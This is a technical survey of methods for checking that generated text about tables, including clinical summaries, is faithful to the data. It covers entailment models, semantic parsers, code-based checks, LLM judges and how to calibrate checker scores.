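Some correct verdicts depend largely on chance. Eisenschlos and colleagues trained nine copies of the smaller model that differed only in the random choices made during training. A typical copy was right on 78.6% of the statements, but all nine were right on only 55.5%. For many of the others, the verdict depended on which copy was used. A tester who can run several copies could send statements with conflicting verdicts to a person, though this wouldn't catch errors that all the copies share.

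*PASTA* (2022) describes another attempt to teach a model such calculations. Its developers generated 1.2 million sentences about tables, hid part of each one and trained the model to fill in the missing part using the table.

### Claims the table cannot settle

TabFact has no neutral label. Chen and colleagues left it out because workers often confused neutral statements with false ones, and they also excluded vague claims and claims that needed outside knowledge. A checker trained on TabFact therefore gets no training on sentences like "The antibiotic caused the rise". It may reject the sentence, which would be the right result in a test of faithfulness, but its training doesn't ensure this.

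The organisers of *SemEval-2021 Task 9* (2021), a competition on tables from scientific papers, tried to add the missing label by pairing statements about one table with a different table and marking the pairs "unknown". Before retraining on these pairs, Table-BERT did poorly on the scientific tables, scoring 56.77 and 45.58 out of 100 on the two measures. Retraining lowered the first score to 52.96 and raised the second to 48.33. The pairs also differ from most unsupported additions, because a statement from another table is usually about a different subject, while an invented cause concerns the right patient and dates.

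Recent work often replaces these trained checkers with general-purpose large language models. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) tests several of them on TabFact and on three newer collections that include the label "not enough info": SciTab, PubHealthTab and MMSci. PubHealthTab is the closest to medical use, with public health claims and untidy tables from many websites.

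*CRAFT* (2026) uses a language model to label each statement true, false or unclear, based only on the table and some extracted evidence. If the two conflict, the table takes precedence. The model also gives its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. It generates this number as text, whereas Table-BERT's probability comes from the calculation that produces its verdict, so a threshold of 0.5 that works for one may be quite wrong for the other.

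## Turning the sentence into a program and running it on the table

A semantic parser translates a sentence into a logical form, a small program that runs on the table and returns true or false. A tester can read this program, whereas an entailment model returns only a probability. The program does the counting and comparing, so the arithmetic is reliable. The translation is the weak point, because a program can run without errors and still test something the sentence does not claim.

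### From words to a program

Chen and colleagues used a semantic parser to calculate SP-Acc for LogicNLG. The parser follows the same steps as an earlier one that Chen and colleagues built for TabFact and described in more detail. Suppose the sentence is "Creatinine was above the limit of 110 on two dates", and the four results in the table are 88, 97, 131 and 118.

The parser first links the sentence to the table by finding the longest strings they share, so it links "creatinine" to the creatinine column. It also stores the numbers 110 and 2.

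The TabFact parser then searches for programs. It has about 50 functions, and certain words make certain functions available. "Above", for example, makes filter_greater available, which keeps only the rows where a column exceeds a given value. The parser applies functions to the stored items, stores each result, and applies further functions to those results. It keeps only programs that end in true or false and have used every stored item. The search stops once it has more than 50 programs or a program exceeds seven steps. It took about 2.5 seconds per statement on three 64-core machines.

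One of the programs it could find for the creatinine sentence is

eq { count { filter_greater { all_rows; creatinine; 110 } }; 2 }

The computer works from the inside out. The filter keeps the rows with 131 and 118, count returns 2, and eq compares this with the 2 from the sentence and returns true.

A neural network then gives each program a score from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the sentence, and the parser uses the result of the highest-scoring one. For N generated sentences,

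SP-Acc = (number of sentences whose top-ranked program returns true) / N

### Learning without correct programs

Nobody had written correct programs for LogicNLG's sentences, so Chen and colleagues trained the ranking network by weak supervision. The network learned from true sentences alone. Any program that returned true for a sentence served as a good example, and any that returned false served as a bad one. Training made this difference as large as possible:

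average score of programs returning true − average score of programs returning false

Suppose a training sentence is "Creatinine was higher than 110 on two dates". In the TabFact parser's word list, any comparative adjective makes both filter_greater and filter_less available. The search could therefore find all of these programs:

| Program | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| eq { count { filter_greater { all_rows; creatinine; 110 } }; 2 } | Two results are above 110 | True |
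| eq { count { filter_less { all_rows; creatinine; 110 } }; 2 } | Two results are below 110 | True |
| eq { count { filter_eq { all_rows; upper limit; 110 } }; 2 } | Two rows have a limit of 110 | False |

The program that counts low results has the wrong meaning, but this table also has two low results, so training rewards that program as much as the correct one. Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, call programs that give correct answers for the wrong reasons spurious. Other tables will often correct the mistake, since most don't have equal numbers of high and low results. But a parser can still learn a false meaning. In an example from *From Language to Programs* (2017), a spurious program would teach the parser that "man in the yellow hat" refers to someone in a red shirt.

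The problem is severe when the only possible answers are true and false, because a wrong program has roughly an even chance of agreeing with the label. In the hand check by Chen and colleagues, the search had found the right program for only 51% of the TabFact statements with correct links. Those were 58% of the sample, so the right program was available for about 30% of all statements. Yet the parser's verdicts on TabFact were 65% accurate. Lucky guesses could explain the difference:

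0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65

This calculation assumes that the parser always picks the right program when it has one, so the true share of lucky verdicts may be even higher.

Testing a program on several inputs makes it less likely that a wrong program passes by luck. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) uses data in which each sentence comes with four different pictures. A program has to give the right answer for all four, which cuts its chance of passing by luck from 1/2 to 1/16. A tester can do something similar by changing the table. Adding a fifth result of 115 to the creatinine table would leave three results above 110 and two below. "Higher than 110 on two dates" would then be false, but the program that counts low results would still return true, which would expose the error.

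In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, Lee, Kim and Jung (2023) compare the results of all the candidate programs and discard those that differ sharply from the majority. Their method helps only if most of the candidates are right. Gupta and colleagues instead favour programs that translate the same phrase in the same way across related inputs.

### How a false sentence passes

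Spurious programs also affect the test itself. The sentence "The limit is 110, and two creatinine readings were lower than the one before" is false, because only one reading fell, from 131 to 118. A correct program would have to compare each row with the row above it, but neither TabFact's function list nor the extended list in Logic2Text has a function that does this for a whole column.

The parser still has to choose from the programs it can build. The words "lower" and "than" both make filter_greater available, and the sentence supplies the numbers 110 and 2. The parser could therefore build the same program as before, which counts the results above 110, gets 2 and returns true. A tester who looked only at the verdict would record a false sentence as faithful.

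True sentences can fail for the same reason. In one TabFact example, checking a statement about a tennis player's wins requires interpreting the score "7-5, 6-4", and the parser has no function that can do that. The parser did barely better than guessing on statements that needed this kind of interpretation, but it did better than Table-BERT on counts and superlatives, where its functions fit the task.

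### SP-Acc beside human judgement

Among the LogicNLG generators, four small networks without language pretraining had SP-Acc scores of 38.0% to 38.9%, the small GPT-2 scored 42.1%, and the medium one scored 44.7%. The highest score, 45.5%, went to a medium GPT-2 that Chen and colleagues had trained to raise its parser score. The order of the other models is plausible, but all the scores fall within 7.5 percentage points, and the parser was right on just 60% of a set of true sentences and minimally altered false ones.

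Liu and colleagues found that the parser often built programs that had nothing to do with the sentence. Their results for generators with and without PLoG training show how little SP-Acc reflects human judgement:

| Generator | SP-Acc (%) | Fully correct, according to people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 48.2 | 40.5 |
| T5-base with PLoG training | 48.9 | 40.0 |
| T5-large | 48.4 | 55.0 |
| T5-large with PLoG training | 54.1 | 66.0 |
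| BART-large | 49.6 | 49.5 |
| BART-large with PLoG training | 50.5 | 67.5 |

The two figures for BART-large almost match by coincidence. PLoG training raised the share of the model's sentences that people accepted by 18 points, but raised its SP-Acc by only 0.9.

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4's SP-Acc rose from 43.2% without examples to 55.4% with two examples and 62.2% with two examples and step-by-step reasoning. People judged 90%, 89% and 92% of its sentences faithful, respectively. The 43.2% score is slightly below that of a GPT-2 system, although people judged only 54% of that system's sentences faithful. The examples may have brought GPT-4's wording closer to what the parser could link, without making the sentences more accurate.

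Zhao and colleagues compared six automatic scores on the other models' sentences, and SP-Acc correlated least with human judgement, at 0.458. By 2025, Onderková and colleagues were treating the entailment models TAPAS and TAPEX as the standard automatic metrics for LogicNLG, and did not list SP-Acc among their scores.

### Logic2Text's annotated programs

Logic2Text supplies what weak supervision lacks, a program for every sentence. Most crowd workers can't write logical forms, so Chen and colleagues asked them questions about each description instead. For a superlative, the questions covered which rows it applied to, which column it ranked, whether it was a maximum or a minimum, and which row contained that value. The researchers then assembled a program from the answers. For "The highest creatinine result was on 17 March", it would be

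eq { hop { argmax { all_rows; creatinine }; date }; 17 March }

Here argmax finds the row with the highest creatinine, hop reads the date in that row, and eq compares it with the date in the sentence.

The researchers ran every program and kept only those that returned true. A program can return true without meaning the same as the description, so they also turned each program back into plain English and asked workers whether the meanings matched. The difference between being true and having the right meaning also appeared when GPT-2 wrote new sentences from the programs. Crowd workers judged 82.4% of a sample true of the table, but in a separate sample, experts found that only 73.0% expressed what the program meant.

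Chen and colleagues suggest using the data in reverse to train a parser that turns sentences into programs, which would learn from real programs instead of ones that give the right result by chance. But the data has only 8,566 training examples, covering seven types of inference. Liu and colleagues note that the functions would need extending to cover operations such as medians and proportions.

Some sentences don't have a single correct program. Liu and colleagues' example is "Alice was the first player that achieved champion in 2010". This could mean that Alice won the first championship of 2010, or that she became the first champion in history, in 2010. A parser has to pick one meaning, and the verdict may depend on which it picks.

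### Checks written as Python code

A language model can write a check in an ordinary programming language, so it doesn't depend on a fixed list of functions. In Python, one line is enough to test whether two creatinine readings were lower than the one before:

(table["creatinine"].diff() < 0).sum() == 2

The differences between successive results are 9, 34 and −13. Only one is negative, so the code correctly returns false.

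Eida and colleagues used this method in Stat-to-Text, their test of quantified statements about 100 synthetic tables. GPT-5.5 created the tables, which covered subjects such as healthcare, retail and sport and had 15 rows and five to ten columns each. The researchers then prompted four other models to write 20 statements per table, mixing claims about all, most, some or none of the entries with conditional claims such as "if a patient smokes, their cholesterol is at least 182".

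The model then received its statements and the table's column headings, but not the cells, and wrote a Python function to test each statement. Each function returned a verdict and a short reason. Hiding the cells forced the model to write code that looked up the values. A model that could see them might work out the answer itself and write a function that always returned true.

However, the model has to guess how the table records information. A column about smoking might contain "yes", "Y" or "true", and "diabetes" might be a column heading or an entry under "diagnosis". The researchers' instructions to the smallest model covered both problems.

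People then judged every statement for 30 tables per model, which came to 600 statements per model. The results table combines the models' scores on all usable tables with the findings from this sample. The numbers of mistakes were calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Accuracy according to the code, all usable tables (%) | True according to people, out of 600 | True statements the code rejected | False statements the code accepted | Agreement with people (%) |
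|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 338 | 90 | 32 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.3 | 452 | 46 | 4 | 91.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3 | 554 | 22 | 2 | 96.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.8 | 579 | 14 | 1 | 97.5 |

Bad checks explain part of Llama 3.1 8B's low score. In the sample, its code accepted 46.7% of its 600 statements, while people accepted 56.3%. People still found the other 262 statements to be false.

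Across all four models, the code wrongly rejected 172 statements and wrongly accepted 39. Eida and colleagues therefore call the automatic scores conservative. That description is fair for the Llama models, whose code was more likely to reject a true statement than to accept a false one (27% against 12% for the smaller model). It is less clearly so for the GPT-OSS models, which made so few false statements that there were few for their code to accept.

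Only one of the 566 statements that GPT-OSS-120B's code accepted was false, which is encouraging for a hospital that wants to know which statements it can trust. The code's rejections were much less reliable. Of the 34 statements it rejected, 14 were true, so about two in five warnings were false alarms.

### One model as both writer and checker

Each model in the study wrote both the statements and the code that checked them, so its score depended on how well it programmed as well as on how accurately it described tables. This exaggerated the differences between models. In the sample, the gap between the smallest and largest models was 47.7 percentage points when measured by the code and 40.2 when measured by people.

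A model may also repeat the same misunderstanding when it writes a statement and when it writes the code to check it. A model that takes "most" to include exactly half could write "Most creatinine results were above the limit" when two of the four were, and then write code that accepts the statement. The study contains little sign of this among the three larger models, whose code accepted only seven of their 215 false statements. But the study's tables were small and tidy. In a real patient record, a model that misread an ambiguous heading while writing a summary could easily misread the heading again while checking the summary.

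A tester can reduce this risk by having a strong model from a different developer write the checks for every generator. Two models could also write checks independently, and a person could review any statement on which they disagree.

The study's published examples of faulty checks all come from Llama 3.1 8B. One statement was that at least one corn farm used less than 645 kg of fertiliser. The code found a farm that used 611 kg, reported it as a violation and returned false. Another function rejected "Most employees have a performance rating of 4.0 or higher" because one employee had a rating of 3.8, treating "most" as "all". In at least eight cases, the code reported no violations but returned false. A simple program could catch this last kind of mistake by comparing the verdict with the reason.

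### Code compared with reasoning in words

Writing code doesn't always work better than reasoning in words. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* compares the two on claims with known labels. These are the percentages of correct verdicts by Qwen3-32B with basic instructions:

| Method | TabFact, complex statements | PubHealthTab | SciTab | MMSci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
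| Answering directly | 64.1 | 84.4 | 52.9 | 68.2 |
| Reasoning in words | 84.5 | 88.3 | 66.4 | 86.5 |
| Using SQL queries | 86.4 | 87.8 | 61.5 | 87.5 |
| Using Python | 85.9 | 85.6 | 58.0 | 87.5 |

All of these methods beat the original TabFact parser, which was right on 58.5% of the complex statements. Python did slightly better than reasoning in words on TabFact but much worse on SciTab, whose claims come from research papers and are often ambiguous. Code can calculate exactly, but it doesn't help the model decide what an ambiguous claim means. PubHealthTab has only 180 test claims, so the small differences between methods there could be due to chance.

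Using an automatic method to improve the instructions raised Python's score on SciTab from 58.0% to 69.2%, slightly above the best score for reasoning in words. Code was also more useful to a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 77.6% on TabFact when it reasoned in words and 82.0% when it used Python. A hospital should therefore compare both methods on its own labelled sentences before choosing one.

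### Ties, rounding, units and vague words

A program needs an exact rule for cases that a reader might pass over. One of GPT-OSS-120B's statements was "Most patients older than 60 have cholesterol above 200". The table had six patients older than 60, and exactly three of them had cholesterol above 200. The code returned false, which is correct if "most" means more than half.

Superlatives raise a similar problem when rows tie. In the LogicNLG medal table, Mexico and Colombia each won three silver medals. If argmax returns only the first row with the highest value, a program will accept "Mexico won the most silver medals" and reject the same claim about Colombia. The tester has to decide whether "the most" allows a tie, and the code should find every row with the highest value.

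Code can also accept a misleading sentence about an empty group. No creatinine result was above 150, so no row violates "Every result above 150 was in February", and standard Python code would accept it. A reader would wrongly conclude that there had been such results. A check can prevent this by requiring at least one matching row. Very small groups are harder to deal with. GPT-OSS-120B wrote "No hypertension patient is a smoker" about a table with only one hypertension patient. The statement is true, but it suggests a pattern that one person can't establish.

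Rounding can make a correct sentence fail the check. The average of the four creatinine results is 108.5, which most people would round to 109. Python's standard rounding function rounds exact halves to the nearest even number, here 108, so a check that uses it would reject "Creatinine averaged 109". Logic2Text's round_eq function accepts approximately equal numbers. For an average given as a whole number, a suitable tolerance is 0.5.

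Unit errors can make a false sentence pass. The upper limit of 110 µmol/L is about 1.24 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). "All four results were above 1.24 mg/dL" is false, but code that compares the numbers without converting them will accept it, since 88, 97, 131 and 118 are all greater than 1.24. If the model's input includes only the table's headings, each heading needs to include the unit. In Stat-to-Text, some headings included it, such as the one for cholesterol, but those for blood pressure did not.

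Medical tables also contain entries that aren't plain numbers, such as ">500", which a laboratory may report when a result is beyond its instrument's range. The instructions for Llama 3.1 8B were to convert numeric columns with a setting that turns unreadable entries into missing values. Python treats a comparison such as "missing value > 110" as false, so a count of results above 110 would leave out the ">500" entry. Code for medical data should stop and report any entry it cannot convert.

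Vague words have no exact rule to program. TabFact avoided the problem by rejecting statements with words such as "few", and its instructions to writers listed even "most" as vague. But a hospital can't reject a summary just for saying that creatinine "rose sharply". It could ask clinicians to define such words in advance, for example as a minimum percentage increase, and give the definitions to the model that writes the code. If a word has no agreed definition, the check should return "cannot decide" and a person should judge the sentence.

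### Code that fails to run

Some programs fail to run. Liu and colleagues trained several models to write logical forms from LogicNLG tables. One of them, BART-large, produced a program that ran and returned true only about half the time. More than 90% of its errors were mistakes of form, such as misspelled function names and mismatched brackets. T5-large succeeded 92% of the time on the same task.

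In Stat-to-Text, between 5 and 14 of each model's tables dropped out at the checking stage. GPT-OSS-20B also failed to produce statements for nine tables, leaving 78 of the original 100. Its accuracy of 87.3% covers only those 78. If every statement about the 13 tables lost during checking were false, its accuracy would fall to about 75%:

0.873 × 78 / 91 ≈ 0.75

The true figure is probably much closer to 87%, because a programming error doesn't make a statement false. But the lost tables may be harder than average, since complicated statements need complicated code. The models also lost different numbers of tables, so their scores aren't based on exactly the same set.

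If the code fails to run, a tester can return the error message to the model and let it try again. If the code still fails, a person should check the statement, and the tester should report how many statements had no automatic verdict. Counting them as false would penalise the generator for the checker's mistakes, and leaving them out could hide the generator's worst sentences.

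## Using a large language model as the judge

A judge model takes in the data and the generated text and lists the errors it finds. It needs no reference text and no fixed list of functions. A tester can tell it in plain English how to treat vague words, misleading phrases and invented causes, for which rules are hard to write in code. But a judge can overlook real errors and report false ones, and its explanations are just as fluent when it is wrong.

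### Asking for each error

The procedure imitates human error marking. The tester gives the model the table, the text, a set of error categories and written guidelines, and asks it to list every error with a reason, the exact wrong words and a category. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* uses the four categories that Kasner and Dušek gave their human annotators: incorrect, not checkable, misleading and other. Its instructions tell the judge to ignore omissions, accept rounded values and return an empty list if the text has no errors. A program then counts the listed errors.

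In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had the judge write each reason before choosing the category, because a reason written afterwards can't influence the choice.

Suppose a system writes this about the creatinine table, in which the results were 88 on 3 March, 97 on 10 March, 131 on 17 March and 118 on 24 March:

"Creatinine rose from 88 µmol/L on 3 March to 131 on 24 March, probably because of dehydration. The 17 March result was above the limit of 110. The four results averaged 105 µmol/L. These figures come from a table."

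A judge could return this list:

| Reason | Wrong words | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The table gives 131 for 17 March and 118 for 24 March | "24 March" | Incorrect |
| The table has no information on causes | "probably because of dehydration" | Not checkable |
| The result of 24 March was above the limit too | "The result of 17 March was above the limit" | Misleading |
| A patient summary doesn't need this remark | "These figures come from a table" | Other |

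This judge missed an error, because the four results average 108.5, not 105. If the tester counts only contradictions and unsupported additions, the judge reports two hallucinations when there are three.

### Six judges and 45 crowd workers

Kasner and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 as judges of 1,200 descriptions of freshly downloaded data about weather, phones and football matches. Four models wrote the descriptions, and two of them, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, also served as judges. Of the 230 crowd workers who took a qualifying test, 50 passed, and 45 of those provided the human marks.

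A program compares a judge with a worker by measuring how much their highlights overlap. Precision is the share of each judge highlight that the worker also highlighted, averaged over the judge's highlights. Recall is the share of each worker highlight that the judge also highlighted, averaged over the worker's highlights. The program combines the two into one score, F1, with the same formula that PARENT uses. For o3-mini, precision was 0.392 and recall 0.285, which gives an F1 of 0.33. Overlapping words count toward that score only if the judge and the worker also chose the same category.

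| Annotator | F1, same category | F1, any category | Errors marked per text | Texts with no marks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.18 | 0.38 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.35 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.23 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.28 | 0.46 | 2.1 | 28.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.45 | 2.4 | 22.5 |
| o3-mini | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.5 | 35.6 |
| Crowd workers | | | 2.5 | 28.8 |

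These scores are low, but people don't agree much either. A second worker marked 475 of the texts, and the three best judges' agreement with the workers was mostly at least as high as the workers' agreement with each other. When seven of the researchers marked the same 12 texts, their average F1 was 0.44.

The workers' marks are therefore a poor standard, and the researchers then checked 108 marks by the judges and 108 by the workers against the data. Of the judges' marks, 52 were fully correct and 26 were wrong, compared with 49 and 31 of the workers' marks. The rest were partly correct, had the wrong category or were impossible to decide.

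DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0, which reason before they answer, were wrong in 2 of their 54 sampled marks, compared with 24 of 54 for the other three judges. The sample gave rare categories the same weight as common ones, so these figures don't show how often a judge is wrong in ordinary use, but the gap is large enough to favour a reasoning model. The check also didn't cover errors that the judges missed, and DeepSeek-R1 marked fewer than half as many errors as the workers did.

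Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowd workers, $10.50 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $3.60 with o3-mini. At that last price, a hospital that generates 2,000 summaries a day could use o3-mini to check them all for about $7, although long patient records would cost more.

### Whole texts or single claims

A judge that receives a whole text must both find the claims and check them. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) separates these jobs. Llama 3.1 70B (2024) first splits a summary into single claims, a step that *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) calls fact decomposition. The same model splits the patient's clinical notes into facts, which go into a searchable database. For each claim, a search retrieves up to 50 related facts. The model then labels the claim supported, not supported or not addressed, and gives a reason.

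In one example, a generated summary says that doctors put a patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact retrieved nursing notes saying the tube was for a procedure, so it labelled the claim "not supported".

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 100 patients from a Boston hospital. Each patient had one summary by a doctor and one by Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers split every summary into sentences and, separately, into single claims, which gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label was usually treated as correct. The records were notes rather than tables, so the study is better evidence about splitting summaries and searching records than about reading numbers.

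| Statements from model-written summaries | Agreement between two clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the final human label |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

The researchers suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. The table doesn't establish this, because a majority label contains fewer slips than one clinician's label and is easier to agree with. Suppose each clinician gives the right label with probability p, and two clinicians seldom make the same mistake. They then agree about p² of the time:

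√0.885 ≈ 94% for single claims

√0.847 ≈ 92% for sentences

By this estimate, VeriFact was about as good as a typical clinician on sentences and worse on single claims. The estimate is rough because clinicians may well make the same mistakes.

Most statements in the model-written summaries were supported, so overall agreement mainly measures how well VeriFact confirms true claims. It did worse on the rest, often labelling a claim "not supported" when the record didn't mention the subject. The doctors' summaries contained many such claims, because the doctors knew things that weren't in the available notes. VeriFact's agreement on single claims from those summaries was about 65%, and it rose to 79.2% when the researchers merged the two negative labels. A tester who only needs to find doubtful claims should merge them too. The clinicians also had difficulty, and seldom agreed unanimously that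 a claim was not supported.

Other failures came from splitting the text into claims and searching for facts to check them against. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said that they had found no heart or lung problem and no infection around the eye. Llama turned part of this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which that scan can't check. The search can also miss the fact that settles a claim. With one search method, agreement on single claims was 70.9% when VeriFact retrieved five facts and 88.8% when it retrieved 50. A small table avoids this problem because all of it fits in the prompt.

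Splitting the text into claims also changes the error rate. If a sentence gives three correct results and one invented cause, its error rate is 100% when counted by sentence and 25% when counted by claim. Two error rates are comparable only if both testers split the text in the same way.

Strong judges gain little accuracy from splitting. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 12 collections of claims about text documents, using a score out of 100 that gives faithful and hallucinated claims equal weight. Splitting the claims further raised GPT-4o's score from 76.1 to 76.6 and lowered GPT-5.2's from 86.1 to 85.9. A strong judge can therefore check a short description of a table all at once, but a long patient record still needs a search like VeriFact's.

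The ten-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 also shows how quickly results for judges go out of date. The newest judges in the studies described here are from 2025, and current models may do considerably better. A tester should measure a current judge on locally marked texts rather than rely on these figures.

Size matters less if developers train a model for the job. Si and colleagues' own checker, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.4. It cost $0.10 to run on 1,200 claims, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. They trained it on text documents, so it might do worse on tables.

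### One judge or several

The researchers behind *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, and three of them marked 240 of the same texts by hand. Their published counts give these average numbers of errors per text:

| Kind of data | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | 4.3 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
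| Charts of health data | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Phone specifications | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Wikidata entries | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Ice hockey results | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The judges marked far more errors than people did in the weather forecasts and fewer in the hockey reports. People may have overlooked errors in the long weather data, or the judges may have invented some. The instruction to count repeated material as a single error may have lowered the judges' totals in the hockey reports. The researchers also chose the inputs partly based on the errors GPT-5.1 had marked, which could have affected its counts.

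The models were even less consistent in the categories they assigned. In the 48 weather forecasts, GPT-5.1 labelled 20 passages not checkable and 7 misleading, while Gemini labelled 1 not checkable and 57 misleading. The three people also hardly agreed on which statements were misleading, so a tester should put little weight on a judge's count of them.

Judges are more dependable for ranking systems. The correlation between the two judges' error counts was 0.67 for individual texts and 0.96 when the counts were averaged for each system. GPT-5.1's averages also correlated with the human ones, at 0.73 to 0.94 depending on the kind of data, although each correlation is based on only four systems. One judge may be enough to choose the better of two generators, but a hospital that needs to know its error rate can't assume that one judge's count is accurate.

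In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a jury of ten models voted on whether clinical summaries contained particular facts, which is a way to find omissions. The jury agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, higher than any single model's. A single physician's kappa was 0.67, though the difference could be due to chance. A cheaper jury of Claude 3.5, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 was also no worse than one physician, within the margin the researchers had set.

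When several models judge together, the voting rule also matters. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* describes a panel of five models that checked summaries of cancer research. The panel agreed best with experts when four models had to accept a fact for it to pass. Adding models also reduced the proportion of hallucinations that the panel accepted.

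A calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of errors, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote then misses

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

Rejecting a statement whenever any judge objects would cut this to 0.8%. But if each judge also rejects 5% of true statements, the stricter rule would send about 14% of true statements to a person for review. Real juries will probably gain less, because models trained on similar text are likely to share some mistakes.

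### Arithmetic, numbers and dates

Judges can get facts wrong even when the table states them plainly. Kasner and colleagues found judges wrongly reporting that the data had no wind speeds. Calculations, such as the creatinine average, are harder. Reasoning before giving a verdict helps, as it did for Qwen3-32B on TabFact, and code can do the calculation exactly.

*StructText* (Kashyap, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) pairs a judge with a separate program that checks numbers and dates. The system turns table rows into short reports, and the evaluation covers 71,539 examples from 49 datasets, including American companies' financial filings. The judge scores each report from 1 to 5 for hallucination, factuality and coherence. It also writes a rationale and labels each sentence supported or unsupported, so a tester can check the scores against these details.

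To check the numbers, the program extracts them from both the row and the report and allows a difference of up to 0.1%. If a table gives revenue as $437.9 million, "$438 million" passes and "$440 million" fails. This works for reports that restate cells, but calculated figures such as revenue growth need a different check. The judge still has to check what each number refers to.

Kashyap and colleagues found that the reports were mostly accurate but less coherent. However, they define factuality inconsistently, in one place as agreement with general knowledge and in another as support from the source data. A judge given both definitions could accept a true claim that isn't in the table. The prompt should state that the table is the only standard.

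### False alarms and the wording of the prompt

In Kasner and colleagues' study, GPT-4o marked at least one error in 95% of the texts and Llama 3.3 in 93%, compared with 71% for the crowd workers. Some of the models' false alarms concerned rounded numbers. GPT-4o also occasionally marked a correct phrase as an error and then wrote in its explanation that the phrase agreed with the data.

Clear guidelines reduce such mistakes. The researchers' instructions said, for example, that 11 °C is an acceptable way to report 10.71 °C. They tried several versions of the prompt on 84 texts that they had marked themselves, and measured F1 with matching categories:

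| Prompt | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full guidelines | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Guidelines removed | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Five worked examples added | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Request to think step by step added | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| No reasons requested | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Removing the guidelines made both models perform worse, while adding worked examples helped one and hurt the other. Asking Llama to think step by step reduced the number of errors it marked from 2.4 per text to 0.8, because it dropped real errors whenever it found some argument for accepting the text. The better results from reasoning models are consistent with this, since their developers trained them to reason before answering.

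Adding examples also made GPT-4o worse at grading clinical summaries in a study described in *Artificial Authority*, a review of judge models in healthcare. In the same study, o3-mini's scores agreed closely with clinicians', and it took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 10 minutes for physicians. A tester should therefore try several prompts on texts that people have already graded, use the best one unchanged for every system being compared, and repeat the trial after changing the judge.

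### Judging its own output

A model may be too lenient when it judges its own text. In VeriFact's original test, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the generated summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. The updated data in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) include verdicts from nine models in the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Researchers can use these verdicts to test whether Llama judged its own summaries more leniently than the other models did.

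There is little direct evidence of this bias in medical work. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a physician checked a judge's verdicts on 37 patients without knowing the source of each answer. Each patient had one AI diagnosis and one human diagnosis, and the judge showed no sign of favouring either. The judge and the physician rarely disagreed, so the test could have missed a modest bias. It also compared AI diagnoses with human ones, not a model's own output with another model's.

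As with code-based checks, the simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different developer than the model being judged. In the cross-domain study, this was true of both judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when they scored the Qwen models. The study also included GPT-4.1, which has the same developer as GPT-5.1, but Gemini's separate scores provide a check on GPT-5.1's judgments of it.

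## Testing the checker and correcting its score

LoFT, a 2023 system tested on LogicNLG, writes sentences from logical forms and uses a checker to filter them. Zhao and colleagues report four scores for its sentences: 53.8% from the parser behind SP-Acc, 61.4% from TAPEX, 67.4% from TAPAS and 86.6% from Table-BERT, the entailment model behind NLI-Acc. At most one of these can be the actual percentage of true sentences. To find out how far off a checker's score is, a tester has to run the checker on sentences that people have already marked true or false.

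### False acceptances and false rejections

Suppose people have marked 300 statements from a hospital's generator, and a checker gives these verdicts on them:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful statements | 216 | 24 | 240 |
| Unfaithful statements | 18 | 42 | 60 |

The true acceptance rate is the share of faithful statements that the checker accepts, here 216/240, or 90%. The false acceptance rate is the share of unfaithful statements that it accepts, 18/60, or 30%. A false acceptance lets an error reach the doctor, while a false rejection takes up some of a reviewer's time.

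Overall accuracy does not show this difference. The checker is right on 258 of the 300 statements, or 86%, but a program that accepted everything would be right on 80% and catch no errors. The checker's score is also less reliable than it looks. It accepts 78% of the statements, close to the true figure of 80%, only because the 18 false acceptances offset most of the 24 false rejections. With the same error rates, it would accept 60% of the statements from a generator that was faithful in only half of them.

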